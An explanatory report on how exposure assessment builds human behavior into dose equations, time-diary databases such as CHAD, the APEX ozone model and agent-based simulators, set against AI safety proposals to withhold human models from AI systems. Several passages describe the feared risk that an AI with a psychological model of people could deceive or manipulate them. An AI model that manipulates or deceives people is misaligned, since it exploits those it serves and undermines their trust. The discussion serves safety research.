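# Human behavior built into exposure assessment and epidemiological data

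## Exposure science and the proposal to keep AI ignorant of people

Exposure science is the study of how people come into contact with chemicals, dust, radiation, microbes and other agents, and how much of each reaches them. Regulators use it to set standards for air and water, license pesticides and decide how far to clean up polluted sites. The work requires chemistry, measurement and a great deal of information about everyday behavior, such as what people drink, where they spend the day and how long they stay at one address.

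Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that know science and engineering but as little as possible about people. Exposure data complicate this proposal because they belong to environmental science, yet a large part of them consists of facts about what people do.

### Exposure, dose and risk

Exposure is contact between a person and an agent. Its size depends on the concentration of the agent and on the duration or frequency of contact. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) stress that the person and the agent must be in the same place at the same time. Dose is the amount that enters the body, and assessors usually express it per kilogram of body weight per day. A dose requires exposure, but exposure doesn't always lead to a dose, because a chemical can touch the skin without getting through it.

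Assessors can estimate how much of a substance reaches someone in three ways. They can measure it at the point of contact, for instance with an air sampler that a volunteer wears. They can work backward from the amount in blood or urine. Or they can calculate it by combining concentrations in the environment with information on when, where and how people encounter them. This last method includes behavior explicitly, through inputs called exposure factors, which EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) defines as "factors related to human behavior and characteristics" that help determine a person's exposure. Examples are the liters of water a person drinks in a day and the hours they spend indoors. The handbook has chapters on drinking, children's mouthing of hands and objects, soil and dust, many foods, daily activities and consumer product use.

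An exposure estimate does not amount to a risk estimate. For that EPA follows a scheme of four steps that the U.S. National Research Council set out in 1983:

1. Hazard identification: assessors establish what harm the substance can do, such as cancer or damage to an organ.
2. Dose-response assessment: they estimate how the harm grows with the dose, generally from tests on animals.
3. Exposure assessment: they estimate how much reaches people, and which people.
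4. Risk characterization: they put the toxicity result and the exposure result together and state how uncertain the answer is.

The toxicity results and the exposure assessment have to use the same measure of dose. If the toxicologists measured the dose as a concentration in blood, EPA requires the exposure assessment to provide concentrations in blood as well.

For harms other than cancer, the putting together can be as simple as a division. The assessor divides the estimated dose by a reference dose, a daily amount that regulators judge unlikely to do harm, and a result above 1 is a warning. For cancer the assessor multiplies dose by potency, and age comes in. Where a carcinogen acts by causing mutations and nobody has data on how its potency varies with age, EPA counts exposure before the age of two at ten times its ordinary weight, and exposure from two to sixteen at three times:

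Lifetime cancer risk = Σ (exposure × duration / 70 years × potency × age factor), summed over the age groups.

For someone who takes in the same dose per kilogram every day of a 70-year life, the age factors raise the calculated risk to about 1.66 times what it would be without them. Small children's behavior therefore matters a good deal, and EPA divides people under 21 into ten age groups, four of them within the first year of life.

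### The dose equation

For anything that people swallow, EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Routes* gives the standard formula for the average daily dose (ADD):

ADD = (C × IR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical unit | Does it describe conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Concentration of the substance in the water, food or soil | µg/L | No |
| IR | Intake rate: how much of the water, food or soil a person takes in | L/day | Yes |
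| EF | Exposure frequency: on how many days contact occurs | days/year | Yes |
| ED | Exposure duration: for how many years contact goes on | years | Yes, for example how long someone keeps the same home |
| BW | Body weight | kg | No, a trait of the body |
| AT | Averaging time: the period over which the assessor spreads the dose | days | No, a choice of the assessor |

Every term above the line except the concentration is wholly or largely a matter of what people do.

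Take drinking water that contains 5 µg of some contaminant per liter. An adult of 80 kg drinks 2 L of it a day on 350 days a year and is away for the other fifteen. For harms other than cancer the averaging time equals the exposure duration, so the years cancel and only the 365 days of each year remain:

ADD = (5 × 2 × 350) / (80 × 365) = 3,500 / 29,200 ≈ 0.12 µg/kg/day

The dose changes if only the drinking habit changes. At 3 L a day it is 0.18 µg/kg/day. At 1 L, perhaps because the same person drinks something else at work, it is 0.06, and a person who drinks only bottled water from another source gets none by this route. If the reference dose for the contaminant were 0.15 µg/kg/day (an invented figure), the 2 L drinker would be at 0.8 times that dose and the 3 L drinker at 1.2 times, even though the water, chemical and body weight are the same. Such differences are routine enough that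 *Exposure Dose Guidance for Water Ingestion* (2023), from the U.S. Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), provides tables of water intake rates and separate estimates for typical and high intake.

For cancer, assessors have traditionally averaged the dose over a nominal lifetime of 70 years, so the exposure duration no longer cancels and the estimate depends on how long people stay at one address. The 2 L drinker's lifetime average is about 0.051 µg/kg/day if the household stays for 30 years and about 0.017 if it moves after 10.

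Behavior makes up more of the exposure calculation when a toddler is exposed to residue on a surface. In that case, EPA replaces the intake rate with three terms: the area of the hand or toy that goes into the mouth each time, how many times an hour this happens, and how many hours a day it can happen.

Behavior can also sit in a formula without having a symbol of its own. The general definition of exposure over a period is an integral of concentration over time,

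E = ∫ C(t) dt,

and this looks like pure chemistry. But C(t) is the concentration wherever the person happens to be at time t. Someone who leaves a kitchen for a busy street and then sits in an office has a different C(t) from a neighbor who stays at home, though the air in all three places is the same for both of them.

Epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in populations and what causes it, provides evidence that animal tests cannot, from people at the doses they actually encounter. Researchers cannot assign people to breathe polluted air for years, so they mostly have to observe people who already differ in many ways. Some of those differences are confounders, factors that affect both the exposure and the disease and so distort the apparent link between them. If poorer families live nearer the highway and also smoke more, comparing lung disease by distance from the highway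 will attribute some of the disease caused by smoking to traffic. To correct for this, researchers must know who smokes, who works with solvents or dust, and who is poor, so they record habits, jobs, schooling and income alongside diagnoses. The same facts help explain exposure. EPA credits several field studies, including one by Dockery and colleagues (1993) on air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities, with helping exposure scientists recognize that people do not all behave alike or encounter the same concentrations.

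### The proposal to withhold human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* is a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Much safety research tries to make an AI learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant urged more work on systems that do not learn this, chiefly because a system that understands people well is better able to deceive or manipulate them.

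Kumar and Garrabrant define human models broadly. Their definition covers models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, approval and observed behavior. It also covers attempts to model or imitate "other aspects of human cognition or behaviour", whether or not they are meant to capture preferences. Read literally, this includes a system that has learned how much tap water adults drink. Their worry about manipulation is narrower. It concerns "a good psychological model of humans", from which a system could work out what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. A table of water intake contains little information of that kind, and the essay leaves open how far beyond psychology the caution should extend. The question matters because they also hold that if human modeling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

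A year later, Hubinger (2020) described a concrete version, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network is computing, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. The expected benefit is that a system without complex models of human behavior would be far less able to deceive people. Hubinger gives protein folding and nanotechnology as suitable problems, and thinks work on them could bring large economic gains and cures for major illnesses. But he notes that a model confined to those subjects could still build other models that are not, and that a system with no knowledge of people would be useless for research on aligning AI with them.

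Protein folding is abstract enough to study without knowing how people behave, but the safety of a new solvent in house paint depends on how long people paint, how often, and whether they open a window. An engineer sizing a school's ventilation has to know how many children sit in a room and for how many hours. A garden pesticide that breaks down in three days poses less risk where families keep toddlers off the lawn for a week than where they do not. Toxicity data alone cannot rank two candidate chemicals by the harm they would do, since a strong poison sealed inside a battery may do less harm than a weak one in drinking water. The EPA already assesses chemicals using standard scenarios for consumers' use of products, workers' exposure, and pesticides around the home.

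Developers could try to keep the exposure half of the calculation away from the system, either by having people calculate the risk of whatever it proposes or by giving it a default, a fixed and usually cautious value used in place of data on what people do. But a system that searches through thousands of designs for a safe one can't judge their safety as it searches if it has only half of the risk estimate, and the default still has to come from somebody's view of how people behave. Kumar and Garrabrant concede the general point with their own example, the design of a city's mass transit. Transit is for people to use, so it is hard even to specify the task without modeling people at all.

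### Four grades of behavioral knowledge

A system could know many things about human conduct, ranging from a figure for water intake to a psychological model. This report divides that range into four grades. The classification is its own and does not come from Kumar and Garrabrant or from Hubinger. The example for each grade involves drinking water, and its details are invented.

A *behavioral statistic* is a figure for how often or how much a population does something, such as the 2 L of tap water that adults in a district drink per day on average. It can be a mean or a whole distribution, even with a separate distribution for each age group.

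An *individual record* shows what one person did, either in sequence or together with that person's other traits. For example, one might show that a 41-year-old school cook gets up at six, drinks two glasses of water, drives to work, spends seven hours in a hot kitchen and refills a bottle at the tap three times. EPA's *Human Exposure Modeling* describes a database of human activity that contains about 180,000 person-days of such records.

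A *response rule* states how behavior changes with circumstances, but not why. For example, people in the district drink half a liter more on days above 30°C. Anyone who has this rule can predict next summer's intake without knowing what thirst is.

A *model of a mind* is a representation of beliefs, wants and reasoning that predicts behavior in new situations, including responses to attempts at influence. Suppose a system represents a young father as believing that the water company hid an earlier leak, wanting above all to protect his baby, and being ready to trust the midwife. The system can then predict how he would respond to a warning he has never received. It can also work out which warning, and from whom, would get him to act differently.

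Read literally, Kumar and Garrabrant's definition covers all four grades once a system has learned from the data. Their fear of manipulation, like Hubinger's reason for STEM AI, applies fully only to a model of a mind. The following sections place each kind of exposure and epidemiological data on the scale. The placement depends only partly on what the data contain, because a recorded quantity can be a proxy from which a learner infers something nobody recorded. Hourly water-meter readings, for example, are a simple statistic, but they show fairly well when a household sleeps and when it goes on holiday.

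Exposure science is moving toward more detailed data on human behavior, for reasons unrelated to AI. According to an EPA glossary (2025), the agency is shifting from the average daily dose toward aggregate assessments, which add up one substance from every source and route, and cumulative assessments, which combine several substances. U.S. law has required cumulative assessments since 1996 for pesticides that share a mechanism of harm. Averages work poorly for these assessments. To find the people with the highest total exposure, an assessor has to know whether those who drink the most tap water also eat the most home-grown vegetables and spend the most time in the garden. That requires records that follow the same person through the day, because separate tables for water, vegetables and gardening don't show whether the same people rank high in all three.

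## Time diaries in air pollution models

To estimate what people breathe, regulators have to track where people go during the day. They do this largely with time diaries, which list what people did and where, usually over 24 hours. Each diary is an individual record, the second of the four grades of behavioral knowledge. Anyone can download EPA's large collection of these diaries for free.

### The Consolidated Human Activity Database

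The Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD) is a collection of time diaries. Graham, Isaacs and colleagues (2019) count 23 studies and 179,250 diary-days in it in *The Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD) Documentation and Users’ Guide*. A diary-day is one person's record of one day. An EPA exposure laboratory started the database in 1997 with three studies from the 1980s, in Cincinnati, Denver and Washington. By 2000 it held 22,968 diary-days.

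Most of the growth since then comes from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the U.S. Census Bureau conducts by telephone for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It supplies 124,517 of the days, or 69%, all from 2003 to 2011. An interviewer asks one person aged 15 or over in each chosen household what they did, how long it took, where they were and who was with them during the 24 hours that began at 4 a.m. the previous day. Each person is interviewed only once, for 15 to 20 minutes. The survey excludes active military personnel and people in nursing homes and prisons.

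ATUS was designed to measure how Americans divide their time between paid work, unpaid work and everything else, so it is weak on some points that matter for air pollution. Its location codes count both the kitchen and the back garden as "home", so CHAD's coders had to infer from the activity whether people were indoors or outdoors. They assumed, for instance, that people sleep and do their housework indoors.

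EPA had sponsored an earlier survey, the National Human Activity Pattern Survey, specifically for exposure modeling. According to *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey (NHAPS)* (2001), interviewers telephoned almost every day from September 1992 to September 1994, completed interviews in 63% of the households they contacted, and obtained diaries from 9,386 people. The respondents spent 87% of their time in buildings and about 6% in vehicles, which leaves only about 7% outdoors. An outdoor monitor alone is therefore a poor measure of what a person breathes.

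EPA has reorganized its research offices since the laboratory built CHAD, and the agency's air office now seems to manage the database. The web page for EPA's *Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD)*, updated in December 2025, lists John Langstaff and Stephen Graham as contacts, and the 2019 guide lists both under the Office of Air Quality Planning and Standards. The current download is still the 2019–2020 version. Its newest diaries date from 2013, so an AI trained on them would learn routines from before the pandemic moved a lot of office work into the home.

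### What a diary-day contains

CHAD stores each day in two files. The questionnaire file has fields for the person's age, sex, weight, race, education (nine levels), occupation (thirteen groups), household income, and type of housing and heating. It also has yes-or-no entries for items such as asthma, heart or lung disease, pregnancy, smoking, time spent around a smoker, and a gas stove in the home. The same file records the day's temperature and rainfall.

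The events file lists the person's activities in order, with start and end times to the minute and a code for each activity and location. In early 2015, EPA expanded the activity codes from 142 to 320, and sports alone now have more than thirty subdivisions.

The table shows an invented day in this format, using real CHAD codes. The respondent is a 36-year-old woman with some college education, a service job in a hospital and a household income of $38,000. She lives in an apartment with a gas stove. She does not smoke, is not pregnant and has no asthma. The day is a Tuesday in July with a high of 91°F and no rain.

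| Time | Location (code) | Activity (code) |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:10 | Bedroom (30125) | Sleep (14500) |
| 06:10–06:30 | Bathroom (30124) | Shower (14112) |
| 06:30–07:00 | Kitchen (30121) | Eat (14400) |
| 07:00–07:40 | Bus (31140) | Travel to work by bus (18210) |
| 07:40–12:00 | Hospital (33200) | Work (10120) |
| 12:00–12:30 | Hospital (33200) | Eat (14400) |
| 12:30–16:00 | Hospital (33200) | Work (10120) |
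| 16:00–16:45 | Bus (31140) | Travel from work by bus (18210) |
| 16:45–17:15 | Grocery store (32300) | Grocery shopping (13211) |
| 17:15–17:30 | On foot (31210) | Travel by foot (18020) |
| 17:30–18:15 | Kitchen (30121) | Cooking (11120) |
| 18:15–18:45 | Kitchen (30121) | Eat (14400) |
| 18:45–19:45 | Park (35810) | Child care: play outdoors (12600) |
| 19:45–20:00 | On foot (31210) | Travel by foot (18020) |
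| 20:00–20:30 | Bedroom (30125) | Child care: talk or read (12400) |
| 20:30–22:15 | Living room (30122) | Watch TV (17223) |
| 22:15–24:00 | Bedroom (30125) | Sleep (14500) |

This day would take up 36 records in CHAD rather than 17, because the database splits events at each hour to match hourly air quality data. The woman spends 88% of the day in buildings and 6% on a bus, which is close to the national average.

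Few real entries are as complete as this one. The ATUS days, more than two thirds of the total, have no information on asthma or smoking. Coders also filled in or changed some entries. In a study of 38 older people in North Carolina, they entered walking when the diary listed "parking lot" with no activity, and eating when it listed "in restaurant". When someone had gone to bed and the diary repeated the last activity of the day until morning, they changed the repeats to sleep. These guesses are sensible, but a learner could not tell them from what the respondents reported, and would treat some of the coders' assumptions about normal life as observations.

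### From diaries to ozone in the lungs

EPA's Air Pollutants Exposure Model (APEX) is a program that uses the diaries to estimate what the residents of a city inhale. CHAD also feeds other EPA models, among them the SHEDS family, which covers household products and children's contact with surfaces. APEX works in six steps:

1. The program creates simulated people. Their ages, sexes and employment follow census figures for each tract, a district of usually 2,500 to 8,000 residents, and census commuting tables determine where the workers among them go.
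2. For each day, it gives each simulated person the diary of a real CHAD respondent of the same sex and similar age, from the same type of day (a weekday or a weekend, for example) and with similar temperatures.
3. It assigns each location in the diary to a microenvironment, which EPA describes as a small space with a roughly uniform concentration. The inside of a home, a school and a bus are examples.
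4. It estimates the concentration in each microenvironment hour by hour. Outdoor values come from monitors or from air quality models. For indoor values the program can apply a factor to the outdoor concentration or use the rate at which outside air replaces the air in the room.
5. It estimates how hard the person is breathing from what they are doing.
6. It joins the results into a series of exposures for each simulated person and counts how many people pass a given level, and how often.

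Breathing depends on the metabolic equivalent of task (MET), the ratio of the energy someone uses in an activity to the energy they use at rest. Graham and colleagues list a value or a distribution for each activity code. Watching television has a MET of 1, eating 1.5 to 2, vacuuming 2.3 to 3.9, playing outdoors with a child 4 to 5, and sustained running 9 to 13.3. For paid work the figure depends on the occupation field, from 1.4 to 2.7 for administrators up to 3.6 to 17 for farm workers. In simplified form, the calculation is:

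Air breathed per minute = MET × resting energy use × oxygen used per unit of energy × air breathed per unit of oxygen

This estimate uses round figures of 1 kcal per minute at rest, 0.2 L of oxygen per kcal and 27 L of air per liter of oxygen. With these figures, the woman in the table breathes 5.4 L of air a minute in front of the television and about 24 L a minute in the park, at 4.5 METs.

Suppose the outdoor ozone stays at 75 parts per billion (ppb) from noon to eight in the evening, and that the concentration is a fifth of this in buildings and two fifths on the bus (all invented figures). During those 480 minutes she is in buildings for 345, on the bus for 45 and in the open air for 90. Her average exposure is

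(345 × 15 + 45 × 30 + 90 × 75) / 480 ≈ 28 ppb.

A boy from the same street who plays outside for six of the eight hours has an average exposure of 60 ppb, and he inhales more air per minute while playing than he would sitting indoors.

Regulators use such estimates mainly to set the national ozone standard, as in EPA's *Health Risk and Exposure Assessment for Ozone* (2014). *Data Sources Available for Modeling Environmental Exposures in the Older Adult Population* (McCurdy, 2010) charts earlier estimates for cities that just meet a standard of 80 ppb over eight hours. It shows the percentage of people who would still have at least one day with an eight-hour exposure above 70 ppb while moderately exercising, with separate figures for all children, children with asthma and the whole population. Because the standard applies to outdoor air, where most people spend little of their day, these percentages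 depend heavily on how many people exercise outdoors during the worst hours, which the models estimate from the diaries.

EPA also expresses the risk as a loss of lung function. *How Untested Modeling Assumptions Influence the U.S. EPA's Estimates of Population-Level Ozone* (2025) describes these estimates, which might give the percentage of 5- to 18-year-olds who, on at least two days between March and November, would lose 10% or more of the air they can blow out in one second. When this percentage is lower under a stricter hypothetical standard, EPA often cites the drop as evidence of the expected health benefits.

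### Building a season from single days

Estimating who has two bad days between March and November requires a diary for every simulated person on each of 275 days. Most CHAD respondents supplied a diary for only one day, so the modeler has to construct the rest, and the method chosen can change the estimate a great deal.

Suppose one summer diary in ten includes a long afternoon outdoors, and the season has 20 high-ozone days. If the program draws a new diary at random for each day, then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the simulated children spend at least one long afternoon outside on a high-ozone day. If each child instead repeats a single diary all season, only 10% of the children do so, but they are outside on all 20 days. The average is two days per child in both cases. A regulator who looks at the percentage of children affected would see a problem that affects most children in the first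 case, and one limited to a minority with very high exposure in the second.

Real children are somewhere in between: some are outdoors more than others all summer, but each also has good and bad days. Glen and colleagues published a method in 2008 for constructing years with this property. The modeler first chooses the habit that matters most for the pollutant, which for ozone is usually time outdoors. The program then ranks the diaries by it within groups of comparable people and days. A statistic called D sets how much of the variation in rank comes from lasting differences between people:

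D = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person)

At D = 0 nobody has a lasting habit, as with the random draws above, and at D = 1 each person keeps the same rank all year. The program gives every simulated child a typical rank and draws diaries scattered around it, with a wider scatter when D is low. It then orders the diaries so that each day's rank has a chosen correlation, A, with the next day's. A high A produces runs of similar days, such as a week at summer camp followed by a week of watching television.

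Values for D and A have to come from people who kept diaries for longer, and CHAD contains some of these diaries. A Seattle study collected up to ten consecutive days from each participant, and the North Carolina study followed its participants for seven days in each of four seasons. But the Seattle participants were older adults, many with heart or lung disease, and 19 children with asthma, and those in North Carolina had high blood pressure or implanted defibrillators. Applying their values to healthy ten-year-olds is a large extrapolation.

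A year built in this way can be good enough for estimating ozone exposure, since it reproduces how much time a person spends outdoors and how that amount persists. It can still be a poor record of a person's life, because the diaries come from different people and an argument or missed bus on Monday has no effect on Tuesday. An AI trained on the assembled years would learn little about how one day leads to the next beyond what the modeler put in through D and A.

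### Staying indoors when the air is bad

APEX matches diaries by temperature, so its simulated people behave differently on hot days than on cool ones. This is a crude rule for how people respond to temperature. People may also respond to the pollution itself, and one of the studies in CHAD investigated whether they do.

The Ozone Averting Behavior Study, by the research institute RTI International, collected diaries of children aged 2 to 12 in the 35 U.S. metropolitan areas with the worst ozone, from July to September 2002 and in August 2003. About half of the children had asthma. Each child contributed up to six nonconsecutive days, and the researchers included both high-ozone and low-ozone days. The study added 2,907 diary-days to CHAD. With this design, researchers can compare the same child on high-ozone and low-ozone days and test whether the difference is larger for children with asthma.

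In *The missing piece*, Mansfield, Johnson and Van Houtven (2006) combined an activity-diary study's estimate of how much less time children spend outdoors on high-ozone days with a survey of what parents would pay to avoid restrictions on a child's time outside. They did this to put a price on this part of the harm from ozone. The CHAD guide relates their work to the CHAD data. Ozone tends to be high when it is hot, so an analyst has to separate the effects of ozone and heat on time outdoors, and CHAD includes temperatures that help with this.

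Other studies used different methods and found effects in the same direction. *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health* found that smog alerts in Southern California significantly reduced daily attendance at two large outdoor facilities. It compared days on either side of the alert cutoff, so a general dislike of hot, smoggy weather is less likely to explain the drop. Accounting for the alerts also made the estimates of ozone's effect on asthma among children and the elderly significantly larger. If people avoid ozone on the worst days, hospital data will make it look less harmful than it is. Epidemiologists therefore sometimes need a rule for how people respond to pollution to measure its toxicity in the population.

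*Averting Behavior and Urban Air Pollution* (1997) found that people who had experienced symptoms from smog spent significantly less time outdoors as ozone rose above the national standard. Many also reported changing other habits, and those with more schooling appeared more likely to do so. CHAD's version of the children's study has entries for asthma and race but none for education or income, so a learner could not find the link to schooling in it.

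The response to bad air also varies with what people believe, but a diary shows only what they did, such as keeping a child indoors. *Parental knowledge and usage of air quality in childhood asthma management* asked parents of children with persistent asthma whether they had ever cut back or changed the child's activity because the air was bad or affecting the child. Of the 17 who had, 15 (88%) thought that air pollution could trigger asthma, compared with 11 of the 23 who had not (48%). The sample is small, and some parents may have come to the belief only after watching their child struggle on a smoggy day.

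### What a sequence model could learn from the diaries

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a series, as a language model predicts the next word. Trained on CHAD, it would learn daily routines very well, such as when people of various ages get up, how long they commute, and what they usually do after dinner. CHAD's quality checks already rely on such regularities. They flag working days when the morning and evening journeys differ by more than a factor of two, and they count hours of sleep and meals so that users can find diaries that lack either.

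The model would also learn a good deal about class. ATUS records education, income, race and occupation for most of its diary days, so the model could relate each of them to sleep, travel, housework and leisure, then infer someone's occupation or income from a day's timetable. The activity codes are also proxies for other traits, since they include practicing religion, gambling, going to a bar, working for a political party, feeling sick and using a nebulizer. Even if a developer deleted every health field from the questionnaire file, some people would still be identifiable as sick from their recorded activities.

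The model would represent households less clearly. ATUS interviews only one member of each household, and although it records who else was present, CHAD's events file has no field for this. The model's data would show the woman in the invented day reading to a child at eight o'clock, but not how the child spent the evening or whether she has a husband who works nights.

How much the model learns about people's thoughts and feelings depends partly on which version of the data it gets. In some years, ATUS included a well-being module that asked respondents how happy, tired or stressed they had felt during particular activities. CHAD has no field for these answers, but it does have one for the original description of an activity, up to 100 characters long, which could include the respondent's reason for doing it. A developer who wanted only the timetable would use the coded activities and drop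 the descriptions.

The coded diaries contain almost nothing on reasons, beliefs or the content of conversations. Conversing has a code, with a MET of 1 to 1.8, and so does thinking and relaxing, at 1 to 1.3. Ozone modelers need no more detail than this, since what people say or think has next to no effect on their breathing. But someone who wanted to influence the woman in the park would need to know why she was there. She might have promised her daughter, been following a doctor's advice, or found the apartment too hot. Each reason suggests a different reaction to a smog alert, but the diary entry would be the same. A model could still predict from thousands of similar evenings that she will probably be in the park again next Tuesday. To predict what she would do in circumstances the diaries do not cover, modelers have to supply motives themselves, and some have built simulated people with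 needs such as hunger and sleep.

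## A simulator that gives its people needs

The Agent-Based Model of Human Activity Patterns (ABMHAP) is a computer program that generates diaries for simulated people. Each simulated person has needs that become less satisfied over time, prompting them to eat, sleep, travel and work. EPA researchers built the program because long diaries of real people are scarce. Brandon, Dionisio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Simulating exposure-related behaviors using agent-based models embedded with needs-based artificial intelligence* that surveys lasting more than a day take a great deal of labor. Respondents also can't report what they never noticed, such as a product that someone else used nearby.

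Assessors want long diaries partly because chemicals can build up in the body. In EPA (2018), Namdi Brandon explains that some of a chemical from one day's product use may remain for days while new exposures add to it. The ozone modelers made their long diaries by joining single days from different people. ABMHAP instead follows one simulated person minute by minute, so oversleeping can disrupt the rest of that person's morning.

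### How the program chooses an activity

The decision method, "needs-based AI", comes from a chapter by Zubek in *Game Programming Gems 8* (2011), a book for people who write video games. To justify applying it to real people, Brandon and colleagues cite Maslow's theory of 1943 that needs govern human decisions, from survival up to personal fulfillment. They modeled four needs:

| Need | Activities that satisfy it | How it runs down |
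|---|---|---|
| Rest | Sleep | Gradually |
| Hunger | Breakfast, lunch, dinner | Gradually |
| Income | Work | All at once, at a set time |
| Travel | Commute to work, commute home | All at once, at a set time |

Each need has a satiation, n(t), which runs from 0 (completely unsatisfied) to 1 (completely satisfied). The simulated person ignores a need until its satiation falls to a threshold, λ, which is 0.2 in the published example. Rest and hunger fall in a straight line at the rate

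(1 − λ) / Δt,

where Δt is the time it takes to get from 1 down to λ. For income and travel, n stays at 1 until the scheduled time and then drops to η, a value between 0 and λ.

A weight converts satiation into urgency:

W(n) = 1 / (n + ε) if n ≤ λ, and W(n) = 0 if n > λ.

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The score of an activity is the urgency it would remove:

Score = W(n before the activity) − W(n after it).

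An activity that fully satisfies a need brings n to 1, where the weight is zero, so its score is simply the weight beforehand. In each simulated minute the program goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the person is free to choose. Nothing interrupts sleep, a meal or a commute, and only lunch can interrupt work.
2. It finds the needs that have fallen to the threshold or below.
3. It looks for objects in the person's current environment (home, workplace or outdoors) that could satisfy those needs. In the language of game programming, each object "advertises" what it can do.
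4. It scores the activities on offer and starts the one with the highest positive score. If there is none, the person stays idle.

### Leaving without breakfast

Suppose a simulated worker finishes dinner at 19:45 and is due to eat breakfast at 8:15, twelve and a half hours later. Hunger's satiation falls from 1 by 0.8 / 12.5 = 0.064 an hour and reaches 0.2 at 8:15. If the worker is up by then, breakfast scores 1 / 0.2 = 5 (ignoring ε). Nothing else is pressing, so the worker eats for fifteen minutes and leaves at 8:30 to start work at 9:00.

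On another morning the worker sleeps until nine. Hunger is down to 0.152, which gives breakfast a score of about 6.6. But the travel need dropped at 8:30. Brandon and colleagues set η for commuting "very low". If it is 0.01, for example, the commute scores 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the worker leaves without eating. Breakfast would score higher only if hunger fell below 0.01, which at this rate would happen at about 11:15. On a Saturday the travel need never drops, so a worker who wakes at nine eats breakfast.

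In the published demonstration, Brandon and colleagues simulated one working adult, or "agent", for a week. They set the mean waking time at eight o'clock, with a deliberately large standard deviation of 2.5 hours. The agent overslept and skipped breakfast on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, and ate before work on Tuesday and Friday. On Saturday it woke well after its usual breakfast time but still ate.

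The needs explain less of this behavior than they seem to. After each meal, the program draws a time for the next one and sets hunger to run down to the threshold at that time, so an agent gets hungry at 8:15 because breakfast was scheduled for 8:15. Needs only make a difference when two activities compete, and the outcome then depends on η, which the researchers set low so that people would rush to work. The rush to work is therefore a modeling assumption, though a reasonable one for most employees, and not a result of the simulation.

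### Fitting the agent to real diaries

ABMHAP describes a person's habits with twelve quantities, such as when they go to bed and how long they take over lunch. Each has a mean for the person's long-term habit and a standard deviation for how much it varies from day to day, which makes 24 numbers per person. The researchers chose the numbers in the demonstration for illustration, so the simulated week shows that the mechanism works, but not that the simulated behavior matches any real person's.

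In a second paper, Brandon and Price calibrated the program with CHAD, EPA's collection of time diaries. The catalog entry *Model code, tech manual, and model input files* covers the data for both publications. EPA's released version of the code can set up agents from CHAD records.

CHAD's single-day diaries are enough to set the average mealtimes among the 24 numbers, but the day-to-day variation has to come from the minority of people who kept diaries for longer, as with D and A in the ozone model. Agreement with CHAD's average mealtimes would be weak evidence for the simulated needs, because the modeler puts those times into the program. A stricter test would compare how often real and simulated people skip breakfast after oversleeping.

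The simulated days are also rather empty. In a sample Monday from Brandon and colleagues, the agent gets home at 17:30 and is idle for five and a quarter hours of the evening, interrupted only by dinner. A real person might clean the kitchen floor in that time, and the researchers expect many exposures to consumer products to happen in such gaps. They suggest adding needs that products satisfy, so that the program could predict when someone uses a product.

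### Motives without beliefs

ABMHAP includes a reason for each act, which CHAD's coded diaries almost entirely lack. The worker skips breakfast because getting to work is more urgent than eating, and the program can apply this reason to mornings that nobody recorded. ABMHAP therefore goes somewhat beyond a response rule. It is also a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, since its purpose is to imitate human decisions.

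It is far from a model of a mind. The agent has no beliefs, so it can't be wrong about anything. When an object advertises that it satisfies hunger, it does. Changing the agent's surroundings could change its behavior. For example, moving the start of work to ten o'clock would give it time for breakfast on some late mornings. But no message could persuade it to eat first, because the program has no way to represent a message or the agent's trust in the sender.

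The agent has no family or friends. Brandon and colleagues consider the program suitable for working adults who live alone, and they leave out child rearing, family activities and working late. Brandon told EPA that a later version could put several agents in one household, where one agent's activity would change another's needs. A simulated parent might then cook because a child is hungry. This would make the schedules more realistic, but the simulation still wouldn't include the parent's understanding of what the child thinks.

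Adding more needs would also require guessing at more motives, such as why the woman in the invented diary took her child to the park. ABMHAP's output alone would give an AI a timetable, but the source code would also show it that hungry people eat and that people who are late for work hurry.

### Diaries written by language models

More recently, researchers have used large language models to write the diaries. Their training text contains a great deal of information about everyday life, so nobody has to program hunger or a working day into the models.

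*Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models Informed by Census and Land-Use Data* (Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3, a general model from Meta, without training it on any travel survey. The researchers invented one resident for each of 2,143 small census areas in Connecticut. They randomly drew whether each resident had a job, based on the local employment rate, and then drew an age bracket and a number of cars. They told the model to act as this person and write a diary of a weekday's trips. The prompt described the neighborhood, including its density and public transport, but never named the town or the state.

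For comparison, the researchers fitted conventional statistical models to a Connecticut travel survey from 2016 and 2017 and used them to produce diaries for the same invented residents. They compared every diary with those of real respondents who had similar traits, such as age, employment, income and number of cars. A "realism score" from 0 to 1 averages four measures: the number of trips, their purposes, the means of transport and the time between trips. Llama 3 averaged 0.692 and the fitted models 0.628. When the researchers pooled all the diaries and compared them with the whole survey, Llama 3 scored 0.779 and the fitted models 0.706.

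Llama 3 did better than the fitted models on the purposes of trips but worse on the number of trips per person and the time between them. Over seven runs, its simulated residents averaged 3.2 trips a day, compared with 3.7 in the survey data. The overall patterns were almost identical across runs, so the shortfall was consistent.

These scores need some caution because the method gives typical people higher scores. The trip measure compares each diary with the average of its group. If that average is 3.7, a real person who made eight trips would score zero, and so would one who stayed home all day. Exposure assessors care about these people, since someone who never leaves a house with a polluted kitchen may have the highest exposure in the area. A model that writes an average day for everybody can score well on realism without representing such people.

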